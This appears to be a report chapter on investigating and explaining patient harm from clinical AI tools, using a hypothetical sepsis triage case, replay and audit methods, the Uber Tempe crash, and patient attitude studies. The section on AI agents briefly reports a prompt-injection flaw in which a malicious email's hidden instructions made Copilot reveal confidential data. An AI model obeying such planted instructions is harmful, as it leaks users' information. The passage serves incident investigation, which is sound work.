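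Critics also point out that root cause analyses tend to produce weak remedies, such as rewriting a policy or retraining staff, which rely on people being more careful. After an AI failure, the obvious weak remedy is an email reminding staff not to rely too much on the software. A strong remedy changes the system so that the error becomes harder to make, for instance by adding an automatic flag to the electronic record. The US National Patient Safety Foundation relaunched the method in 2015 as "root cause analysis and action" to encourage stronger remedies. A 2013 study found fewer adverse events at veterans' hospitals that did more of these analyses, which is some evidence for the method, but hospitals that investigate diligently are probably safer in other ways too.

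### Methods that examine the whole system

Some safety researchers want to drop the idea of a root cause altogether. *Systems Analysis of Clinical Incidents* (Vincent, Adams and colleagues, 2024) is a new edition of the London Protocol, a method that hospitals in many countries have used since 2004. The new edition calls the term "root cause" misleading because harm usually follows from a chain of events and many contributing conditions. It also says that once the patient and family have had their explanation, the main purpose of an investigation is to learn what the event reveals about the rest of the system.

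Investigators using the Protocol first establish the chronology and identify what went well. They then list specific problems in the care, such as "surgeon not informed of patient's latex allergy" rather than "poor communication", which is too vague. Next they check which safeguards worked or failed, then look for contributory factors at eight levels, from the patient's condition up to national finances and regulation. Vincent and colleagues added a level for information systems and technology to the earlier seven, partly because of AI. *From Blame to Learning* (2025), a review of the new edition, says that if an AI tool makes a wrong diagnosis, investigators should also examine how the tool fitted into the clinic's work, how staff were trained and what they did to check its results.

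NHS England made a similar change nationally when it launched the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) in 2020, which has since replaced rules under which every serious incident led to a further investigation. Under PSIRF, hospitals look at six parts of the work system: people, tasks, tools and technology, the organisation, the physical setting and outside pressures. They now investigate fewer events in depth, choosing them according to national requirements and local priorities, so a missed case of sepsis might get only a brief review. The hospital would still owe the patient an account under Regulation 20, but might have less information to include.

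Another method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, who treats an accident as a failure of control. Investigators draw a diagram of everyone and everything that was supposed to keep the process safe, from the software and the nurse to the hospital's managers, the vendor and the regulator. For each, they work out the responsibilities, the actions taken, the information available and why those actions seemed reasonable at the time.

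CAST suits an opaque tool because investigators can describe a component by what it receives and sends out. In Ibrahim and Hudson's hypothetical sepsis case, a beta-blocker slowed the patient's heart and hid a sign that the triage system relied on. The nurse believed the patient was at low risk because the screen showed a low score, with no warning that the score might be unreliable for people on beta-blockers. The managers who set the alert threshold may never have seen figures on missed cases, and the vendor may never have heard about them either. Somebody could supply each of these missing pieces of feedback without understanding the model.

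### Old and new reports compared

It is not yet clear that systems methods lead to better remedies. In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) compared reports from a large English mental health trust before and after it adopted PSIRF. They took all seven full investigations from the first year under PSIRF and seven chosen at random from the 28 in a year under the old framework. They scored each report from 0 (little evidence) to 2 (good evidence) on eight qualities, such as whether investigators had involved the people affected with compassion and avoided blaming language.

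The average score rose from 1.09 to 1.73. The score for involving patients, families and staff rose most, from 0.86 to the maximum of 2. The number of recommendations rose from 57 to 135, but they were no stronger. Challinor and colleagues classed 82% of the old recommendations and 89% of the new ones as administrative controls, the weakest category, which includes training and policy updates. The most common recommendation under both approaches was to remind staff of an existing policy or standard. Only nine recommendations across all 14 reports involved changing an IT system.

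The study covered only 14 reports from one trust. The new investigations all concerned homicides or non-accidental deaths, while the old ones included a medication error and a case of aggression. The scoring tool also measures how well a report meets the aims of the new approach, so reports written under that approach had an advantage. The finding about weak remedies is more convincing because it goes against what the reformers hoped for. It suggests that the new methods have so far done more to improve conversations with families than to support the promise that the same thing will not happen again.

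### Securing the evidence

Investigators' first task is to preserve the evidence. For a risk score, they need the exact version of the model, its settings (including the alert threshold), the patient's data as the tool received it, and the score with the time it appeared. They also need a copy of what staff saw, because a nurse who saw a green box marked "low risk" had different information from one who saw "6%", even if the model's output was identical.

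Existing guidance does little to prompt investigators to collect software logs. AHRQ's checklist omits them, and so does Vincent and colleagues' list of evidence to collect, which names medical records, medicine bottles and tubing. Hospitals may also leave the right people out of an investigation. HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a 2026 report on prescribing software in English hospitals, found that digital safety teams and patient safety teams may work separately and that formal reporting did not reliably capture problems with the software.

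The same HSSIB report points to hazard logs as a useful source of evidence. English standards require both the maker of a health IT system and the hospital using it to keep a log of foreseeable dangers and the measures taken against them. If the triage tool's log mentions beta-blockers, someone foresaw the problem, and investigators can ask how the warning was handled. If it doesn't, they have found a gap in the risk assessment without having to examine the model.

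Aircraft carry flight recorders that save data automatically, so it is available after a crash. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an equivalent, which they called an "ethical black box". It would keep a time-stamped record of the robot's sensor readings, decisions and motor commands. Winfield and colleagues later drafted an open standard for such recorders in social robots, and planned staged accidents in which volunteers would play the casualty, the witnesses and the investigators. Such a recorder would show what a robot did and what information it had, but not necessarily why a neural network reached that decision from that information.

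Logs may also be deleted before investigators ask for them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers arrange for no storage. Companies have good reasons to delete data, particularly medical data. But a hospital investigation may take 45 days under AHRQ's timetable, so a team that waits until its final fortnight to request the logs could find them gone. The paper suggests storing complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs investigation, or from the start in settings where mistakes could be severe. Hospital care is clearly one of those settings.

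### The Tempe investigation

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how much investigators can learn from good logs. It covers the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car approached at about 45 mph. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. Uber gave investigators data from the whole trip and, at their request, played back what the sensors had detected. The investigators used this to build a timeline in fractions of a second.

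The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. It then changed the classification several times but never identified her correctly. With each change, the software stopped using its record of her earlier positions, which showed her walking steadily across the road, and predicted her path from the new label. It might expect something labelled as a vehicle to continue along its lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary.

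The system detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at this point to keep the car from braking violently for false alarms. The operator got no alert when the delay began. With about 0.2 seconds left, the software would brake hard only if that would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

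A camera facing the operator showed her looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber, because of its poor safety culture, had done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.

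A layperson can follow nearly all of this, although the car used complex software. The one-second delay, the discarded history and the limit on braking were rules that Uber's engineers had written, and people could read and question them. The account gives much more detail on why a change of label was dangerous than on why the labels kept changing. Hospital AI also has readable rules around the model, such as the alert threshold, which patients the tool covers and who receives an alert. Investigators should start with these rules, since they may explain much of the harm.

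Uber also told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). That claim could not show what the old version did, so investigators had to learn this from the original logs. They depended on Uber to supply and play back those logs, and a hospital has less leverage over a vendor than a federal agency has.

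### Checking the sepsis patient's data

In the sepsis case, the triage tool estimated the patient's risk of sepsis at 6%, below the 15% threshold for an alert. All figures for her case and for the hospital's past patients are invented.

Investigators first check that the clocks in the hospital's records and the tool's log agree, then combine the two into one timeline. Suppose a nurse decided at 18:10 that a patient could wait, and the tool's score appeared at 18:13. The score could have reassured staff afterwards, but it did not cause the nurse's decision. If the score came first, the nurse may have relied on it.

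They then compare the data the tool received with the patient's notes. Her heart rate might have been 88 at the bedside but missing from the tool's input, in which case the software may have substituted an average. If the nurse typed "mildly confused" in a free-text box and the tool reads only the numbered fields, the model never received that information. This check might therefore explain in an afternoon why her confusion counted for so little.

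### Replay

Replay means running the same system version again on the recorded inputs, either unchanged or altered. Investigators run the unchanged inputs first, which should give 6% again. If the result is 9%, the version, the settings or the data must differ from those used on the night of the event, and investigators should find the difference before trying anything else.

Suppose the run does give 6%. The investigators then change her heart rate from 88 to 115, leave everything else alone, and get 24%, which would have triggered an alert. With this version of the tool and the rest of her data, that change alone was enough to move her across the threshold. The investigators can establish this without examining the model's internal workings. The result is also stronger evidence than a feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a score, because they changed the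 input and observed what happened.

They can test the effect of her confusion the same way, by deleting it from her record. If the score stays at 6%, her confusion did not affect the tool's output in her case. The data check should show whether the information failed to arrive or the model received it and gave it no weight.

The figure of 115 is a doctor's estimate of what her heart rate would have been without the drug, so investigators should repeat the replay with every rate from 88 upwards. If the score passes 15% at 98, almost any reasonable estimate leads to the same conclusion, but if it passes only at 113, the conclusion depends heavily on the estimate.

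It also doesn't show that an alert would have saved her from septic shock. That depends on how quickly staff normally respond to alerts and how ill she already was, which investigators would need to learn from doctors and the hospital's own records.

### Past patients and the algorithmic audit

A replay explains one case. To find out whether other patients are at risk, investigators need to test the tool on many past cases. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for this, adapted from earlier work by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues.

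In the audit designed by Liu and colleagues, auditors define what the tool is for and what harm it could do, then map how data reaches it and how staff act on its output. They rank the possible failures by severity and likelihood, and collect the documents, data and earlier test results. They then test the tool by looking for features that its known errors share, measuring its accuracy in particular groups, and altering inputs to see what makes it fail. Finally, they decide whether to keep the tool, restrict it, add human checks or withdraw it. The audit is meant mainly to catch problems before they cause harm, but the tests are equally useful afterwards.

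They consider access to the model's code useful but rarely obtainable, because vendors protect it. They think auditors can get most of the benefit by feeding the model new cases and recording the outputs. They also give low priority to obtaining all the training data, because a description of who was in it will often suggest where the tool is weak.

One example is a program that detects broken hips on X-rays. It was wrong in 2.5% of cases overall. An auditor reviewed the errors one by one and found that many involved abnormal bones or joints. The auditor then labelled every such case in the data and found that the program was wrong in 50% of them. It had also missed a fracture that was extremely obvious to a person. A patient with deformed hips would learn far more from the 50% figure than from the 2.5%, and investigators can calculate both without explaining the neural network.

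Suppose the hospital finds 1,000 past patients with confirmed sepsis, and the sepsis tool missed 70 of the 200 who were taking beta-blockers (35%) and 120 of the 800 who were not (15%). The gap of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Confounding is a likelier one. People on beta-blockers tend to be older, and older people with sepsis are less likely to have a fever, which could also keep their scores down. The investigators should therefore compare patients of similar ages. The same 1,000 patients might divide like this:

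| Age group | Missed, on beta-blockers | Missed, not on beta-blockers |
|---|---|---|
| 75 and over | 60 of 150 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Under 75 | 10 of 50 (20%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| All | 70 of 200 (35%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |

Within each age group the gap is 10 points, so age accounts for half of the original gap. The rest might be due to the drug, or to the heart disease for which doctors prescribed it. Liu and colleagues warn that subgroup results are exploratory, both for reasons like this and because auditors who test enough groups will find a bad one by chance. Investigators should confirm the finding in a larger sample before treating it as settled.

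The table also shows why the hospital needs the replay. If the tool had missed the 200 patients on beta-blockers at the same rates as people of their age who were not taking them, it would still have missed 50 (30% of 150, plus 10% of 50). The drug could therefore account for only about 20 of the 70 misses. From the records alone, investigators would have to judge that, for any given one of the 70 patients, the beta-blocker probably did not make the difference. They can judge otherwise for this woman because changing her heart rate in the replay changed the result.

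The group of 1,000 patients may also be incomplete, because hospitals do not routinely confirm whether each of a tool's outputs was right. If an alert makes doctors look for sepsis, some patients who never triggered one may have died or recovered without a diagnosis, and their sepsis would be missing from the records. The true miss rates could therefore be higher than these.

### How replay can go wrong

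Altering one input can create a patient who could not exist. In the sepsis replay, the heart rate rises to 115 while the blood pressure and breathing rate stay the same, though in a real patient they might have changed too. Liu and colleagues point out that AI systems become less predictable as inputs move away from the training data. Investigators may therefore learn little about a real patient from the score for an impossible one. They can guard against this by finding past patients who resembled her but had higher heart rates, and checking that the tool scored them at around 24% as well.

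Updates are a more common obstacle. If the vendor has replaced the model since the event, a replay tests only the new version. The result might reassure future patients, as Uber's test of its revised software was meant to, but a score of 20% from the new model would not explain a score of 6% from the old one. This is a good reason to ask the vendor on the first day to keep the old version running.

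Language models add another difficulty because the same input can produce different outputs. To investigate the scribe that left out "null" and turned a clear test result into a sign of nerve damage, investigators could run the recording through the same version 100 times. If the word disappears in four of the runs (an invented figure), the fault is real and will affect other patients. If it never disappears, the software may still be at fault, because a fault that occurs in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 100 runs. Saving the settings that control randomness helps investigators reproduce the output, though it may not make the output identical.

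Investigators need the audio recording to work out how an AI scribe introduced an error, but suppliers often delete it soon after the software writes the note, to protect privacy. Investigators then have only the note and two people's memories of the conversation. They may be able to show that the note is wrong, for example by comparing it with a laboratory report, but not whether the software misheard a word, dropped it or invented the sentence. A hospital could reduce this problem by keeping audio for a few weeks, and longer when someone reports an error, though patients would have somewhat less privacy.

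### How staff used the output

The NTSB had video of the operator's eyes, but hospitals have to rely on records, interviews and observation. Vincent and colleagues recommend establishing the facts with each member of staff before discussing what went wrong, and they warn that a decision that was reasonable at the time can look plainly mistaken afterwards. They also suggest watching ordinary work in the department and asking staff to re-enact how they would normally do the task.

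For the sepsis patient, investigators would want to know whether the nurse was worried before seeing the score. They could also check how often staff had called a senior doctor to a confused patient with a low score. If staff did so regularly, something unusual happened that evening, such as a staff shortage. If they almost never did, the tool was in practice making the decision, whatever the hospital's policy on clinical judgment, and the remedy would have to involve more than this one nurse.

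Investigators should interview staff before the technical work is finished, because memories don't last as long as logs. Staff who have heard that "the computer got it wrong" may also start to remember relying on it more or less than they did.

### When the AI can act

An AI agent can go wrong at many more points than a risk score, which only produces a number, because an agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a booking system. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of failure into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task and surroundings, such as an ambiguous request or an unavailable tool. Cognitive errors are visible failures in what the agent did, though Ezell and colleagues stress that the term does not imply a human-like mind.

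Suppose a hospital's agent is asked to arrange an urgent follow-up scan, and the scan never takes place. The agent may have overlooked the request in a long letter, taken "urgent" to mean within three months, chosen the wrong clinic, or filled in the form correctly and missed an error message from the booking system. Each error causes the same delay for the patient but needs a different remedy. To tell them apart, investigators need a timestamped record of the instructions, the letter, the agent's actions and the booking system's replies.

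Ezell and colleagues show how little outsiders can conclude without such records. In 2025 security researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential information. The public notices described the flaw, but not whether the assistant had failed to recognise the email's hidden instructions as hostile or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work, which can give investigators useful leads. This reasoning does not always match how the model reached its output, so investigators should check it against what the agent did.

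### The English investigation of AI scribes

Most hospitals cannot develop these skills for every product they buy, and some of the work only needs to be done once. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, began investigating AI scribes in August 2026. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* explains that it did so because hospitals are adopting scribes quickly, national attention has focused more on saving time than on safety, and the routes for reporting AI incidents may be too immature to reveal new risks.

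HSSIB's investigators will look at how AI scribes have harmed or could harm patients, and at who is thought to be accountable for the scribes' safety, locally and nationally. They will use an analysis framework developed for AI systems in general, which the announcement does not describe. If it works for scribes, other investigators could presumably use it for triage tools and image readers. HSSIB has invited patients and families to contribute and expects to report in summer 2027.

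The investigation covers adult care in acute hospitals but not general practice, where many doctors use similar software. A patient with a false diagnosis in their notes may learn from the report how such errors arise, but will still need the hospital to explain their own case because of HSSIB's confidentiality rules. A patient harmed this autumn would have to wait until next summer for even the general explanation.

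### What the sepsis patient could be told

Vincent and colleagues advise telling the patient immediately, before anyone understands the causes, and adding to the account as more becomes known. In the first few days, once staff have checked the order of events, a senior doctor could truthfully tell the sepsis patient something like this:

> "You had sepsis when you came in, and we did not recognise it for several hours. A computer program that estimates the risk of sepsis rated yours as low, and we delayed a senior doctor's review partly because of that. I'm sorry. We don't yet know why the rating was so low. You take a beta-blocker, which can slow the heart and hide one of the signs of sepsis, and we are checking whether that affected the rating. For now, our staff will not rely on low ratings for anyone taking these drugs. We have asked the company to keep the version of the program we used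 that night. I will meet you again in four weeks, even if we have no answer."

Mentioning the beta-blocker so early is somewhat risky because it may turn out to be irrelevant and she may remember it as the cause. But she still takes the drug and could be back in an emergency department next month, where it would help if she warned the staff. The doctor truthfully presents it as something the hospital is checking.

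After the investigation, the doctor could tell her much more:

> "We ran the same program on your information again. It gave a risk of 6%, as it did that night, and it alerts us at 15%. When we changed only your heart rate, from 88 to 115, it gave 24%, so a faster heart rate would have set off the alert. We think your beta-blocker kept your heart rate down, although we can't know exactly what it would have been otherwise. We also found that the program took no account of your confusion. We should have acted on your confusion ourselves. We looked at 1,000 earlier patients with sepsis, and the program missed 35 in every 100 who took beta-blockers and 15 in every 100 who didn't. Part of that difference is because people on these drugs are older. We can't tell you why the program depends so much on heart rate, because the company has not explained it. With an alert, you would probably have had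 treatment sooner, but we can't be certain that it would have prevented you from becoming so ill. From now on, a senior doctor will see every patient who arrives newly confused, whatever the score."

The doctor should not tell her that the beta-blocker caused the miss, because the replay does not support a claim that strong. The doctor also should not say that such a miss cannot happen again, because the new rule for confused patients would have helped her but would not help a patient on beta-blockers who arrives without confusion. If she asks about those patients, the doctor should admit that the program will keep missing some of them until the vendor changes it or the hospital stops using it for them.

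## Interviews and surveys: what patients, the public and clinicians say

The statements suggested for the sepsis patient assume that she would want an apology from a doctor she can meet again, figures on how often the program fails, and an admission that nobody can fully explain it. Several research teams have asked patients what they would expect after an error involving AI. Almost all these patients were imagining the error, so their answers are an uncertain guide to what injured people want.

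### The interview studies

In February 2023 a Stockholm hospital was running a trial in which AI read mammograms alongside two radiologists. For *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024), Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues invited 63 women who came there for screening and interviewed the 16 who agreed, none of whom had ever had breast cancer. After explaining that both AI and radiologists can miss a cancer, the interviewer asked whether it would matter which of them had missed it, and who would be responsible if it was the AI.

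*Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (Berger, Håland and Solbjør, 2025) reports interviews with 18 men in Norway who had low-risk prostate cancer. Their doctors had used an AI tool that analyses MRI scans to help diagnose them, but the errors discussed in the interviews were hypothetical. Several of the men had a limited understanding of what the tool had done. All 18 had consented to its use, and the researchers belonged to the wider project that developed it, so the interviews are probably biased towards trust.

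Maris, Koçar and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, spoke to 15 Dutch and 9 German patients who had a heart condition that can kill without warning, an implanted defibrillator, or both. The researchers described four future scenarios to them in which AI played a growing part in deciding who should get a defibrillator, with no doctor in the last one.

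In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 prostate cancer patients at the university hospital in Liège, Belgium. They then interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians about a planned tool that would help decide whether a man needs a biopsy. They asked the patients whether the doctor, the developer or both should be responsible for an error.

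*Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines 25 interview and focus-group studies with 528 participants in total. It includes the Swedish and Norwegian studies, so it does not independently confirm their findings.

### Forgiving a doctor and forgiving a machine

In all four interview studies, patients said they would forgive a doctor's error more readily than an AI's. The Norwegian men repeatedly said "to err is human". One cardiac patient noticed that this meant expecting more from the AI than from the cardiologist, and found that strange.

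People gave different reasons for this, which call for different responses from a hospital. Most of the Swedish women thought that health care technology should not make mistakes, and wondered why anyone would introduce it if it did. Every diagnostic tool misses some cases, so hospitals cannot meet that standard and can only correct the expectation beforehand.

Two of the women argued more convincingly that a radiologist having a bad day might miss a few cancers, but a software fault could be repeated across everyone it screens. A patient who thinks this way will want to know whether the hospital has rechecked other people's scans.

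Some of the Norwegian men felt they could forgive an error only if a person had made it. One said he could forgive a doctor because everybody has made mistakes that could have turned out badly. The Belgian patients' preference for human error was linked to their view of the physician as someone who could take responsibility and explain. A meeting with a doctor might meet this wish for responsibility and explanation, which a lower error rate would not.

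A few of the Swedish women, however, said that neither people nor AI could be right every time, and many would accept AI if it found more cancers than radiologists do. Asking whether it would be different if the AI missed the cancer may also have influenced the answers by suggesting that it might be. Samples of 16 or 18 people can reveal people's reasons, but they cannot show how common each reason is or how much more harshly people would judge the AI.

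### Someone who will answer for it

Patients agreed most strongly that a human must be responsible. "There has to be a physician behind it," one of the Belgian patients said. A Norwegian man said that if the machine made a mistake, there would be nobody to blame. The cardiac patients all rejected the scenario without a doctor, and one of them said AI could not give a second opinion because that would require another doctor or scientist to look at the same data. Of the 28 Belgians who were unsure about AI or did not want it used in their care, about half rated accountability for errors as a high concern.

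Hou and colleagues found material on trust and accountability in 13 of their 25 studies and rated their confidence in this theme as high. Patients in these studies were unsure whether the developer, the hospital or the clinician would be responsible if an AI system went wrong, and this made them uneasy about its use.

A patient who wants someone to be "responsible" may want someone to blame, someone to explain what happened, someone to put it right, or someone to pay. One doctor could explain what happened while the hospital pays and the vendor repairs the software. The interviews mostly don't separate these meanings, so a patient who wants a physician "behind" the AI is not necessarily asking for that physician to be found negligent.

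Patients also disagreed about who is responsible. Most of the Swedish women who addressed the question named the radiologist, but one thought that even a radiologist's mistake might come from a flaw in the equipment. Berger and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients divided responsibility for an AI misdiagnosis, assigning most to the hospital, then the radiologist, then the developers. The Belgian patients focused much more on the physician, but the interviewers had offered them only the doctor and the developer as options. Koshmanova and colleagues acknowledge that the way they asked the question may have affected the result.

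Patients can also have concerns when a doctor makes the final decision. One Norwegian man said his trust in the whole health system would suffer if a doctor dismissed something the AI had flagged as suspicious and a cancer developed over the following year. One of the Swedish women thought radiologists should not disregard the AI when it signals a possible cancer. A hospital that defends itself by stressing that a doctor was in charge may therefore have to explain why the doctor overruled the AI.

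### What they would want explained

The cardiac patients most wanted to see the AI's track record and how many patients had come before them, which is a performance-level explanation. Few asked for technical detail. One compared an AI result to a blood test, where a patient can see that a value is below normal without being able to explain why. The Norwegian men did not think they needed to understand how the tool worked, but they expected their doctors to understand it and explain it in plain language.

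This suggests that opacity bothers patients less than it bothers ethicists, at least while a doctor they trust is present. When Maris and colleagues took the doctor away, several patients wanted to ask the system itself how it had reached its conclusion. Being harmed might have a similar effect, because a patient who was content to rely on the doctor's confidence in a tool has much more reason to ask how it works once that confidence has proved misplaced.

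The Belgian patients were split on whether a doctor needs to mention AI. One compared AI to a plumber's tools, which he would not ask about. Another wanted to know, because the doctor's opinion would then be partly the AI's. Twelve of the 51 patients surveyed could not say whether AI had played a part in their diagnosis. If something had gone wrong, they could have first learned that AI was involved when they were told about the injury.

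### Challenging and correcting the record

Hou and colleagues also report that patients want to be able to question an AI's judgment and have it corrected. One participant said that if the AI was wrong, they would want to correct it rather than have it "collect data and make assumptions". Another already had several mistakes in their medical chart and worried that an AI would learn from them.

There is less evidence for this wish than for accountability. Both remarks come from one American focus-group study with 87 participants, and the high confidence rating applies to the broader theme of trust and accountability, not to this wish alone. The participants were also talking mainly about wrong data and assumptions, which are easier to put right than an injury.

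Sometimes only the patient can spot an AI's mistake. Healthwatch England heard from a person with a communication disability whose AI-generated notes in the NHS app matched neither the person's memory nor what they had meant to say. A doctor checking those notes could easily have approved them. Healthwatch England recommends that services tell patients whom to contact about errors in their records, and that regulators make clear which body will take the complaint if the service does not resolve it.

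### Polls and public deliberations

Larger studies ask less about what should happen after harm. Healthwatch England commissioned YouGov to poll 4,039 adults in April 2026, and 69% said they would be more comfortable with AI scribes if the health professional clearly committed to checking their accuracy. A practice should be careful about how it makes that promise, since the London patient's false diagnoses got past a human check. If an error gets through after such a promise, the practice has to explain both the error and the failure to catch it.

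The poll also suggests that an explanation might often have to begin by telling the patient that AI was used. Of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of anyone using a scribe. In many cases no one was using one, but some patients may not have been told. Healthwatch England separately collected 44 accounts from people who chose to write in. In two of the published accounts, patients who found out afterwards that their practice had used AI said they felt "violated", though neither mentioned a mistake in the notes. A patient who learns about the AI and the harm at the same time may well be angry about both.

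The National Commission also gathered public views before it made its recommendations. In March 2026 the charity coalition National Voices ran online workshops for it with 26 people: 11 aged 16 to 25, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. They discussed an AI scribe, a triage and booking system, and a diagnostic tool. Participants prioritised accountability for harm over technical explainability, but they also asked for plain-language information about what AI was doing in their care. The group was small and was chosen because researchers often overlook people like them, but few other public studies have addressed the choice between accountability and explainability so directly.

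In December 2025, 2,214 UK adults on an Ipsos survey panel answered questions about regulating AI in health care. They put patient safety, accountability and explainability ahead of innovation, speed and economic benefit. Many thought AI should be at least as safe as the best health professionals, and a minority thought it would never be safe enough. Telling an injured patient who holds either view that the hospital's AI tool makes no more mistakes than the average doctor would confirm to them that the hospital should not have been using it.

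The Commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, also held three workshops, with expert briefings, for 75 people in England and Wales. Participants wanted stricter scrutiny of riskier tools and continuous monitoring of tools in use. Such monitoring would also give hospitals error rates to cite after a failure.

American participants put more emphasis on knowing who is in charge of a tool. *Community perspectives on health AI* (Ryan, Sielaff and colleagues, 2026) reports on five online deliberations held in Michigan in 2024 with 159 people, who each spent five and a half hours on expert presentations and small-group discussion. Participants wanted to know when AI was part of their care, how it reached decisions and which people were responsible for it. Ryan and colleagues suggest that health systems name a staff member to handle questions and concerns about AI, which would also give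 injured patients a first point of contact. Of the participants, 47% worked in health care, so they were probably better informed than most patients, and perhaps more sympathetic to staff.

These studies contain much more about who should answer for harm than about what the harmed person should receive. The clearest warning about redress came from lawyers, clinicians, regulators and NHS bodies at a meeting held for the Commission. They said patients may not know that AI influenced their care and may find it very hard to prove that it caused their injury. This expert view of the obstacles doesn't establish whether patients would want money, further treatment, a corrected record or something else.

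### Whether clinicians feel ready to disclose

Patients are unlikely to get the explanations they want if staff do not feel able to give them. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* reports a 2026 survey of 109 professionals connected with a medical university in Timișoara, Romania. They rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that they could explain, document and report an AI-related error. Nurses, who spend the most time with patients, averaged 2.8, the lowest score of any profession. Legal and compliance staff, who may never meet a patient, averaged 3.8, the highest. However, the scale combined talking to patients with reporting to the institution, so a lawyer could score well through confidence in the paperwork alone. Only 11 respondents were legal or compliance staff.

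The 43 respondents who had witnessed an AI error or near miss were more confident than the rest (3.4 against 2.9). They were also more inclined to change how they worked to protect themselves legally (3.6 against 3.2). Experience with AI errors seems to be associated with both readiness to speak and a stronger urge to be careful. The survey cannot show which would have more influence when a family was waiting for an answer.

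People who knew more about the rules on liability also tended to be more confident about disclosure. The correlation was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it fell only to 0.41 after the researchers adjusted for profession. Training might therefore help, but confident people may also be more likely to learn the rules. The researchers did not observe any actual disclosures, and Gallagher's focus groups suggested that doctors' practice can fall short of their principles.

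Some of the Belgian physicians already leave AI out of routine conversations. A radiologist feared that mentioning it would make reports less clear, and a urologist said that doctors give patients the main reasoning, not every discussion behind it. Others in the group thought patients should know when AI contributes to a decision. Leaving AI out is reasonable when care goes well, but after an injury the doctor would have to introduce it for the first time and explain why nobody had mentioned it before.

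Junior doctors in Sydney were more united on this. *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia* (Coen, McCarthy and Anderson, 2026) surveyed 30 of them at two hospitals, about a third of those eligible, and 89% said clinicians should tell patients when they use AI. The question was about telling patients in advance, and agreeing to that is much easier than telling someone that the AI has harmed them.

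### Whom clinicians and patients hold responsible

Coen and colleagues also asked who is responsible for an adverse event in which AI was used. The junior doctors answered as follows:

| Responsible party | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 38% |
| Clinician and hospital or health district | 24% |
| Clinician and AI developer | 21% |
| Hospital or health district and AI developer | 14% |
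| All three | 3% |
| AI developer alone | 0% |

The clinician appears in 86% of the answers, the hospital or health district in 41% and the developer in 38%. These figures are rough because there were so few respondents, but the gap between the clinician and the other two is large.

Doctors and patients therefore mostly see the doctor as responsible, though for different reasons. Patients want someone they can find and question. The Belgian physicians accepted that they remained responsible, but several resented it because they do not control how the systems work. One radiologist said that if doctors still had to supervise everything and remained responsible, the software was "not worth the money", and that the developers should take responsibility.

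Both groups give the hospital less attention than its role in choosing and configuring the tool deserves. Patients may overlook it because they deal with a doctor, and researchers sometimes leave it out of their questions, as in Liège. Patients' understandable wish to deal with a person risks making the clinician the "liability sink" that the National Commission warned about.

### People who have actually been harmed

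None of the four interview studies recruited people because AI had harmed them, and neither did any of the 25 studies in the synthesis, as Hou and colleagues describe them. The Health Foundation reviewed 32 British studies of public attitudes for the National Commission and found that most used hypothetical scenarios. Researchers therefore still largely have to infer what people want after an AI system has injured them.

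There are good reasons to doubt that imagined reactions match real ones. The people in these studies mostly trusted their health services, and 90% of the Belgian patients rated their previous care as good or very good. People can easily say they would forgive a doctor they like for a mistake that has not happened. An injured patient may be in pain, out of work or grieving, and may already suspect that staff are hiding something.

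The closest thing to direct testimony is the account of the health worker who was given a false diagnosis that staff called a typo. The interviews suggest that people accept an ordinary human slip more easily than a failure by AI, but this patient found the explanation part of what was traumatising. One account proves little, but people may forgive an error described as human only if they believe a human made it.

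Human doctors had already let down two of the cardiac patients. Staff at one woman's first hospital suggested that her severe fatigue was in her head, but a second hospital later found a genetic abnormality. The other woman came to doubt that she had needed several of her treatments, including her defibrillator. Both hoped that AI would act as a check on doctors' opinions. Patients with experiences like these may not share the others' preference for human judgment, and such experiences are more likely among people who have suffered harm.

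Research with patients harmed by ordinary errors can fill part of the gap. Moore and colleagues, for example, interviewed patients and relatives who had been through real injuries and disclosure programmes. The wish for early acknowledgement, an apology and some sign of change probably comes from being injured, whatever the cause, so hospitals can reasonably assume that people harmed in events involving AI will want these too.

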